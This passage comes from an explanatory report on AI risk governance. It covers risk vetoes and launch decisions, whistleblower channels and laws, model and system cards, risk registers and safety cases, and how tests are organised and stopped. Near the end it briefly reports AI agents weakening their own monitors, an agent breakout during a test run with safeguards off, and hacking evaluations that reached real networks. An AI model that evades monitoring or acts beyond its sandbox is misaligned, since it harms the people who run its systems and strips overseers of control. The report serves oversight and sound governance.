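| Chief risk officer (risk function) | Any risk that may exceed the company's limits | Yes, for up to 14 days | Whether the evidence meets the limits |
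| Chief executive | Anything | Yes | The launch |
| Head of internal audit | How the company reached its decision | No | What to audit |
| Board's safety committee | Anything | Yes | Whether to overrule the chief executive |

The company allows the agent to exceed a customer's budget in no more than 1 session in 1,000. The builders run 300 test sessions, see no overspending and propose to launch on Tuesday. An analyst in the risk function objects that 300 sessions are too few. By a standard rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 300 sessions that is 1 in 100, ten times the limit. To show that the agent meets the limit, the company would need about 3,000 sessions without overspending, which would take nine more days of testing.

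The product lead doesn't want to wait, so the chief risk officer delays the launch. The longer test finds overspending in 8 of 3,000 sessions, or 1 in 375. An agent that fails at that rate has a 45 per cent chance of passing the original test. The chief executive could still launch, but she would have to explain her reasons in writing to the board's safety committee. She postpones the launch until the builders add a spending cap that the agent cannot change.

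Four months later, internal auditors read the records of the last twelve launches. In seven of them, the risk team received the final version less than three days before launch. Nobody had complained, because each review period was only slightly shorter than the last. The board then sets a minimum review period.

Evidence from banking suggests that the "three lines of defence" structure depends heavily on the standing of the people in it. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied large US banks and found that those with stronger, more independent risk functions before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may have appointed stronger risk officers, so the study does not prove that the officers reduced the bad loans. Many British banks had also adopted the three lines, and a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the system had promoted a "wholly misplaced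 sense of security", partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, the year before it collapsed.

Few AI developers promise even this much. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75 per cent, described a similar post in detail. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. These scores date from 2025 and measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it promised. Governance is also where developers could improve most by copying one another. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, compared with a median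 of 20 per cent.

Internal auditors still work for the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose adding outside auditors who can see governance records and interview staff, which could show whether objections ever change a decision. Under their proposal, companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from a larger market for audits. Brundage and colleagues do acknowledge that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

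### Where a rejected concern can go

Suppose the chief risk officer had accepted the 300 clean sessions and told the analyst to drop the matter. The analyst could then escalate her concern to the chief executive, which is the quickest route. This works best if the company has already said who must answer an escalated concern and by when, but it works badly if everyone above her gets a bonus for launching on time.

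An internal reporting channel would let her go around them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from two groups that work on AI risk, says the channel should be anonymous and independent of executives and company lawyers, ideally with the board in charge. The person who reports should get monthly updates, and directors should see the reports every quarter. But anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team. If only four people knew about the 300 sessions, her manager could probably guess who wrote the report.

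She might do better to approach a director openly. The board can overrule the chief executive, but its members usually know less about the system than she does and hear about it mainly from managers. She would need to explain, in terms a non-specialist could repeat at the next meeting, why 300 sessions are too few.

Outside the company, she could speak confidentially to a regulator, a state attorney general or a member of Congress. Ganz and Koch stress that this helps only if the authority has the power to act and staff who understand AI. An official who cannot tell a weak test from a strong one will probably ask the company, which will report that the agent passed.

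Going public requires nobody's permission and can quickly attract political attention. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned, partly because the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alarm grew after his statement, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senators were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors to test products. Leaders of large AI companies were also calling for a slower pace, so it's hard to say how much difference his resignation made. Coxon was also warning about a whole industry. A newspaper would have little use for a narrower complaint, such as one about 300 test sessions, but a competent regulator could act on it the same day.

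### The 2024 dispute and published policies

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

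In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet covered by any law. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms against people who raise risk-related concerns, and to let people report such concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. If that failed, they wanted to be able to go public without retaliation.

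OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. The same month, Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its scaling policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. It also committed not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in summer 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, was still campaigning for developers to publish their policies in July 2026. Even if an unpublished policy is good, an employee cannot easily ask an outside lawyer about it without revealing that she is thinking of using it.

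A policy also cannot establish why someone was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell which account is right, and those colleagues may keep quiet in case they lose their jobs for speaking up.

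### Legal protection in California, Europe and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects certain employees who tell managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities about a breach of the act or a catastrophic danger to the public. The act defines this danger as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety risks qualify. An engineer in another role who discovers a catastrophic risk would have to rely on another law. The analyst at the cloud company has a qualifying job, but a runaway bill does not meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion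 of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Unlike most US law, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for example where danger is imminent. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. The EU's AI Office has opened its own channel for them. A European whistleblower still needs to point to a breach of the law, but ignoring a known danger could be one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

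The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 to fill the gap. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. It would not offer the financial rewards that people who report securities fraud sometimes receive.

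The bill has a much lower threshold than California's law. A danger would have to be "substantial and specific". Sayidali and colleagues point out that this test has protected federal employees for decades without courts requiring a catastrophe. They apply the test to the Hugging Face attack. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the breakout and warned a government body, she would have had a good case for protection under the bill, while it is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

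Congress has not yet passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, although 22 groups backed it in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* publicises. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists only one of the 23 members of the committee responsible for it as a cosponsor. In June 2026 the Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. At the end of that month, lawmakers were still discussing what to add to the defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both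 chambers, and four of the bill's six cosponsors are Democrats, so a new version seems likely.

### Leaks, false alarms and unused channels

Developers have good reasons for keeping some things secret. An account of how an agent escaped from a test could help somebody else's agent do the same, and an employee who copies files may expose customers' data. These risks are a strong reason not to protect every disclosure to the press, but they have little force against confidential reports to an authority that can keep a secret. Ganz and Koch themselves do not recommend legal protection for public disclosures in the US. They call it unprecedented there, which is a slight overstatement because federal employees who talk to the press are sometimes protected. Staff who are unsure whether a concern is serious can also get advice without giving secrets away, through an AI Whistleblower Initiative service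 that lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously.

Many concerns will turn out to be mistaken. Whistleblower laws usually allow for this by requiring only a belief that someone with similar expertise would have found reasonable, not proof. How much a false alarm disrupts a company depends on the response it triggers. A company can handle dozens that each start a two-day check, but very few that each stop a launch. It should therefore make reporting easy for everyone, but give only a few people the power to delay a launch and require them to justify using it.

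Ganz and Koch argue that the reports are worthwhile because whistleblowers uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, and internal audits only 16.5 per cent. These figures closely match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which also counted tips from customers and suppliers. Employees supplied about half of the tips, so their share of all cases was nearer 20 per cent, still more than that of internal audits. But fraud is easier to confirm than a dangerous tendency in a model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often a report about AI would lead to action.

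A reporting channel doesn't work if employees are afraid to use it. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity, so a dismissal could cost one of them roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone. Existing whistleblower laws do not explicitly mention equity, although courts would probably let a wrongly dismissed employee recover it. Foreign employees may lose the right to stay in the country before a court hears their case. Outside California, some employers can argue that whistleblower law does not protect safety researchers because reporting dangers is part of their job. Ganz and Koch want legislators to close these gaps and to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report.

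They think the main reason staff don't raise concerns is that they expect nothing to happen. A company can change that without waiting for Congress, by telling staff what it did about earlier concerns and why it rejected some of them. It should be suspicious if a reporting channel has received no reports in a year, because staff may distrust the channel rather than have no concerns. A director could send a harmless test report to see how long a response takes.

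## How teams document risks and impacts

Somebody at the hypothetical cloud company had recorded when each final version reached the risk team, which is how the internal auditors noticed that review periods were shrinking. AI developers keep several kinds of risk records. People often mix up their names, but the records have different authors and readers and help with different decisions.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

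A datasheet describes the data that a team uses to train or test a model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), naming them after the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who create a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should use it for. Gebru and colleagues advise them to read all the questions before collecting any data, so they can still change their plans if an answer reveals a problem. For example, an insurance company that bought all its test letters from one domestic supplier would have to write that down, and a colleague might then ask about foreign letters.

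A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and helps people decide whether to use it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the cards so that buyers and engineers could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the proposal's nine sections, which include the model's intended use and the data its developers tested it on. Developers also break down the test results by group. One of the two examples in the 2018 paper is a program that detects smiles. For such a program, an overall accuracy of 95 per cent could hide frequent failures on older women.

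The template suited models designed for a single task. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that it has room for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments, which are central to general-purpose models. Frontier developers therefore publish system cards, which are much longer and cover a model together with its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A description of the model alone would not distinguish them, because the difference is that Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

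Companies don't always distinguish between "model card" and "system card." Shortly after release, Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" in one place in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, but continued to call the previous model's document a model card.

### Impact assessments, risk registers and safety cases

An impact assessment starts with the people a system may affect. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives voluntary guidance on when to carry one out and what to record, including intended uses and foreseeable misuse. It leaves the organisation to decide how much harm is acceptable.

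Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions, and they must publish the result. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. The software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for mitigation may deduct 15 per cent from its impact score. A system that scores 55 per cent of the maximum can therefore drop from Level III to Level II and no longer need a human decision-maker. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has a reason to rate its own safeguards generously.

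The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private organisations, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They must then notify a regulator of the results. This duty has not yet taken effect because legislators postponed the rules on high-risk systems. It will fall mainly on the organisation using the system. A hospital, for example, may know its patients far better than the developer does but know very little about how the model behaves under stress, so it will need the developer's documents to do the assessment properly.

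A risk register is a working list of known risks. Each entry has an owner, a judgement of likelihood and severity, a planned response and a status. A team may finish an impact assessment in a month, but it keeps the register open as long as the system is in use.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for gaps in it. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds: that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause one, that the model can be trusted not to try, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The evidence for the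 first kind weakens as models become more capable.

Some frontier developers also publish risk reports. Anthropic prepared one on Claude Opus 4.6 that assessed the danger of sabotage by the model and the safeguards against it. The company's scaling policy has since provided for regular reports that cover its models together. That should help with risks that build up too slowly for any single launch document to capture, such as a growing dependence on AI agents inside the company.

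| Document | Usual author | Main reader | When | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | People who create a dataset | Teams that might use the data | During collection, with updates | Whether the data suit the purpose |
| Model card | Model's developer | Engineers and buyers | At release | Which model to use, and for what |
| System card | Frontier developer | Customers, researchers and officials | At launch, with corrections | Whether and how to rely on the system |
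| Impact assessment | Organisation planning to use or build a system | Managers, regulators and affected people | Before use, and after major changes | Whether the effects on people are acceptable |
| Risk register | Product and risk teams | Managers and auditors | Continuously | What to fix next, and who must do it |
| Safety case | Developer or operator | Somebody with power to refuse | Before a launch or major change | Whether to permit a stated use |
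| Risk report | Frontier developer | Outside reviewers and the public | At intervals | Whether total risk is still acceptable |

### A worked register entry

A hypothetical public agency has spent three months testing a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits. Before the trial, it decided to make the service permanent only if wrong advice misled no more than 20 people a month. Benefits specialists then checked a random sample of 2,000 conversations and found wrong answers about eligibility in 30 of them.

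The chatbot handles 40,000 conversations a month. If 1.5 per cent of them contain a wrong answer and one person in ten acts on it, as the product team thinks, an estimated 60 people are misled every month (40,000 × 0.015 × 0.1), three times the limit. The agency changes the chatbot, checks another 2,000 conversations and completes the entry.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Wrong advice leads people to miss a benefit or claim one they are not entitled to | Trial conversations |
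| Conversations | 40,000 a month | Measured from logs |
| Wrong on eligibility | 1.5% (30 of 2,000) | Measured in a random sample |
| People who act on a wrong answer | One in ten | Guessed by the product team |
| People misled | 60 a month | Calculated, partly from a guess |
| Severity | High: months without income, or a debt to repay | Judged by two caseworkers |
| Group most affected | People writing in a second language (14 wrong of 300, against 16 of 1,700 for everyone else) | Measured, but in a small sample |
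| Mitigation | The chatbot shows the official rule, never tells anyone not to apply, and passes complicated cases to a caseworker | Design change |
| Remaining risk | 0.4% wrong (8 of 2,000), so 16 people a month | Error rate measured, one in ten still guessed |
| Owner | Ines Moreau, head of benefits advice | Named by the agency |
| Reopen if | The model or a benefit rule changes; a monthly sample finds more than 0.5% wrong; more than one in eight people act on wrong answers; or someone loses a payment | Agency policy |

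The estimate of 16 people a month depends on a guess about how many people act on a wrong answer. If one in eight did, the chatbot would mislead 20 people a month, which is the limit, and if three in ten did, it would mislead 48.

The original error rate was also uncertain. Finding 30 errors in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.0 to 2.1 per cent, which would put the first estimate of 60 between 40 and 86. Varying the guessed share of people who acted on wrong advice from one in twenty to three in ten gives a wider range, from 30 to 180. The agency would therefore learn more by finding out what people did with the advice than by checking another 2,000 conversations. It could telephone the 30 people who received wrong answers, correct the advice and ask whether they had acted on it. If three had, the true share could still be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent, so the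 entry should stay marked as provisional.

The overall figure also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are spread among users. In the first sample, people writing in a second language had 15 per cent of the conversations but nearly half the errors. The second sample again included 300 of their conversations, which contained five of the eight remaining errors. Their error rate is now 1.7 per cent, higher than the overall rate the agency had found unacceptable. Moreau could reasonably refuse to close the entry until she has set a limit for that group as well.

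A model card for the chatbot could report the same error rates. It would probably not include the number of people misled, which depends on how busy the service is and what users do next. The developer often doesn't have data on either.

### What the GPT-6 Astra system card contains

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its preparedness framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reports that it strengthened the protections against harmful use. A customer needs to know about both the capability and the protections when deciding whether to connect such a model to its network.

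The system card also covers OpenAI's alignment evaluations and HealthBench, a test of how well a model answers questions about health. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the original evaluations, so the card had contained unreliable figures for 19 days. OpenAI recorded the date and reason in a public changelog, which is much better than correcting the figures silently, but the mistake shows that publishing a result does not mean somebody has checked it.

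The changelog also shows how quickly a card goes out of date. The same day, OpenAI added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added one on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day with access to a customer's accounts can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window, so tests at launch could not show whether dots were safe.

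In their documents, developers tend to leave out how they made the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. It assessed OpenAI on an earlier model, o3, and gave the company no points for disclosing basic facts such as the model's size and architecture, the properties of its training data, or the computing power used to train it. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

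OpenAI wrote the framework under which it classified Astra, and it publishes the system card itself. Outside organisations test some frontier models for particular dangers before release, but nobody signs off a whole system card as an auditor signs off a company's accounts. Anthropic went somewhat further with its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It removed passages from the public version that it thought would help people misuse the model or reveal commercial secrets, but it showed the full text to its internal Stress-Testing Team and wider technical staff, and promised access to some external reviewers. The external reviewers matter most, because employees cannot easily contradict a published conclusion and the public cannot see the removed passages.

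Developers also shorten their assessments by comparing a new model with one they have already released. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it likewise concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Repeating every investigation for a weaker model would waste time that testers could spend on a stronger one. But any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the next, as mistakes did when NASA compared O-ring damage from one flight to another.

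Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated", meaning that models do too well for the tests to distinguish between them. He says the company relies on informal judgement instead. Expert judgement can be sound, but an outsider cannot repeat it.

### The duty to document in Europe and California

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives developers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they comply with their mandatory duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.

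Under the transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form describing the model, its training data, computing power, energy use and intended uses. It must keep the form up to date and retain it for ten years after putting the model on the market. Some of the information goes to companies that build products on the model, and some goes to regulators only when they ask. The form covers many of the facts that OpenAI did not publish about o3, but it doesn't make them public.

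The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts such a model on the market. It can take up to 15 more working days if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This makes it closer to a safety case than to a system card, and the conditions serve the same purpose as the reopening events in Moreau's entry. For its most capable models, a company must generally update the report at least every six months. The public may see only a summary.

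California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They may include the report in a system card. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can face legal trouble for unfounded reassurances in a system card.

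Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the European code scored slightly higher on transparency than those that did not. This is weak evidence that the code works, because the companies mostly prepared their disclosures in May and June 2025, before the code was final, and companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

### How complete the documents are

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of model cards. It covered all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 42.8 per cent, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used a keyword search to see which of the usual sections each card contained.

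| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Far more developers described how they had built a model than explained where it might fail. A keyword search does not show whether a section is accurate or useful, so the share of cards that described limitations well was probably even lower. The figures are also four years old, and most of the models came from individuals and small teams rather than frontier developers.

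Smaller studies since then have found a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90 per cent described the model's architecture, but only about 60 per cent named unsuitable uses. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that the creators of public datasets usually explain what their data are for but often leave out how they collected and processed them, which gives users little help in working out which people are missing from the data.

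Liang and colleagues noticed that automation can get a neglected section filled in. Software that estimated a model's carbon emissions wrote about 85 per cent of the sections on environmental impact. This works for something a computer can measure, such as energy use, but it would be a bad way to write about who might suffer from a wrong answer, because a generic paragraph would make it look as if somebody had thought about the question.

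Wan and colleagues' index concentrates on large companies. They defined 100 disclosures and awarded one point for each. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 judgements. The companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The final mean was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

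Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities at release, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did so for risks. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks because capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue.

The mean score had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The comparison doesn't establish that, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, many of the new ones were harder, and the set of companies changed. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, against 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher, though Anthropic lost five points without submitting a report in 2025 and Meta lost 29 despite submitting one. Some companies did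 disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The finding that nine of 13 companies did not publish risk evaluations at release is more reliable than the claimed trend.

Even full documents can be hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare several new models after a week of releases in September. They found that developers often test different things, and that those reporting the same test may use different versions, tools or settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI. A shared format would help, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes one that links each reported score to information about the test and the conditions of the run. The format is permissive,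 so a developer could still leave out an unflattering result, but the omission would be easier to see.

There is very little evidence on whether better documents change what people do. Liang and colleagues ran the most direct test. One of them wrote detailed cards, each taking about 40 minutes, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent for the 16 models in one batch, while a comparison group showed no significant change. For the other 26 models the cards made no detectable difference, possibly because the following weeks included the Thanksgiving holiday. At best, these results show that a good card attracts users. The researchers did not measure whether anyone decided against a model after reading its limitations, which would matter more for safety.

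### Records made before and after the decision

A cynic would say that companies write these documents after they have decided to launch, mainly to protect themselves. The cards offer some support for this view. Among the 100 most downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' study, 89.2 per cent of the sections on limitations contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use, compared with 11.6 per cent for all cards. A disclaimer can be a useful warning, but it also moves the blame to the user. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of a card that OpenAI published in November, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that much of a system card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" and looks exactly as one would expect.

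Even a safety case, which somebody is supposed to challenge, can become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the safety case not long before, but it did not identify the danger. The aircraft was already flying, so nobody was using the safety case to decide whether it should. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. About 40 per cent of the hazards in the safety case were still open when BAE Systems presented the work as finished.

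The best evidence that recording a plan in advance can constrain people later comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease and related conditions, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. From 2000, researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by, and only 2 of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit. Registration made it harder to search the results for an outcome that had improved and present it as the aim of the trial. Other things also changed, including the standard care that new treatments had to beat, so registration may explain only part of the fall. An AI company with many test results and a launch date faces the same temptation to choose which results to emphasize after seeing them.

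AI developers publish some commitments in advance, and outsiders hold them to the wording. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic first described a promise it had made with the previous model as covering "all future models" above a certain level of capability. Five days after the launch, it corrected this to "all future frontier models" to match the original promise. The earlier document determined what the company had to do, although here the correction made the promise narrower.

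A company can also change the commitment itself. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic changed its description of a dangerous level of biological or chemical capability. The old description covered models that could significantly help people make novel weapons. The new one requires that a model be able to substitute for scarce human experts, which he considers strictly harder to reach. He says the company's policy correctly describes the change as a revision, while the system card presents it as a clarification. If he is right, the earlier text allowed an outsider to notice the change and object, but did not prevent it.

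The wish for legal protection also affects what people write before a decision. Company lawyers may discourage frank assessments, since a court could later order the company to hand them over. Staff then discuss the worst risks in meetings and write down the milder ones. A company can reduce the problem by giving the full assessment to a regulator or outside reviewer in confidence and publishing a shorter version, as the European code allows. This doesn't remove the fear of being sued, but it lets someone outside the company compare the two versions.

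Documents written well before launch are more useful for this purpose. A system card comes out at launch, when the company has already spent the money and told its customers, so it can do little to change that launch. An impact assessment or a register entry can be written months earlier. The benefits agency set its limit of 20 people before the trial, so it had to change the chatbot when the first result was 60. If it had waited until the second sample to set a limit, it could have chosen any number above 16 and called the result a success. An auditor can check whether a limit was set in advance by comparing its date with the date of the first test result, and by finding out who could have changed the limit in between.

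## How testing is organised and who may stop it

Setting a pass mark before seeing the results, as the benefits agency did with its limit of 20 people, keeps a team honest about what it finds, but doesn't prevent the test itself from harming anyone. Preventing harm requires somebody to check where the system is running, watch it, and have the power to switch it off.

### The testing routine

The hypothetical cloud company has added a spending cap to its agent and now needs to test whether it works. The table lists the steps of a sound test, how an approaching launch date tends to affect each one, and who outside the product team could notice the effect.

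| Step | What a deadline tends to do | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| State the question and pass mark | The team sets the mark after seeing early results | The risk function stores a dated copy |
| Name an owner | The product lead takes the job because nobody else is free | The owner reports to someone outside the product team |
| Check the test environment | The team reuses last month's machines without checking them | Someone who did not build the environment tries to get out of it |
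| Obtain consent | The team assumes that a public website needs no permission | The website's operator can refuse |
| Watch the run | Agents run all weekend and someone reads the logs on Monday | A monitoring team has its own view of the network |
| Stop on stated conditions | An alert becomes something to look into later | A manager outside the project approves any restart |
| Record the result | Failed runs disappear as "setup problems" | An auditor compares runs started with runs reported |
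| Decide on release | A near pass becomes a pass | The risk function confirms that the result meets the mark |

The company's pass mark is still 3,000 sessions without overspending. An agent that overspends slightly more often than the limit of 1 session in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the builders can rerun the test after each failure and report the first success, five attempts raise the same agent's chance to more than 22 per cent. The plan therefore has to state how many attempts the builders get and what they must change before each new one.

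The owner is responsible for the whole test. One team may write the tasks, an outside firm may supply the machines and another team may run the model. Each can do its own job properly and still be wrong about what the others have done, so the owner has to ask each of them what they have done. The owner also needs a deputy with the same powers, because tests continue when the owner is ill or on holiday.

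A description of a test environment may be wrong, so checking the environment means testing it directly. Before anyone loads the model, someone who did not set up the test machine can try to reach an outside address from it. If the connection works, the machine is online, even if the contract specifies otherwise.

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Testers have good reason to do this, because a filter that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also hides what the model could do without it. But the test then needs closer supervision to make up for the missing filter. A team can disable the software that blocks an action and keep the software that alerts a person to it.

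Stopping a test should be much easier than delaying a launch. A false alarm usually wastes some computing time, so a company can let anyone watching a run stop it without asking permission. It should be stricter about restarting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the voluntary practices US agencies published in October 2026 include a way to terminate an agent's activity quickly and call for organisations to start or resume a run only once leadership is satisfied.

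The conditions for stopping a test should be things a person can observe, such as "any connection to an address outside the test network". "Dangerous behaviour" is too vague, because it leaves whoever is on duty to decide what counts. Software should stop the test automatically when the clearest conditions are met, since an agent can send thousands of requests before anyone reads the first alert.

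Long training runs are harder to stop because a pause can leave very expensive computers idle. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify the training. The run can still continue while people discuss a sign. A stated stopping condition would pause it until they had decided.

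Records matter most for runs that went badly. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar advises companies to keep logs where the agent cannot reach them, because agents have weakened their own monitors in the past. He would also check an agent's account of its actions before relying on it.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

Anthropic's three intrusions, disclosed in July 2026, began with a misunderstanding that left a partner's test machines online during an evaluation of how well Claude models could hack. The people who prepared the runs assumed that the network was closed and told the models so in their instructions. They would have discovered the mistake if they had tried to connect to the internet from the partner's machines when they first used them.

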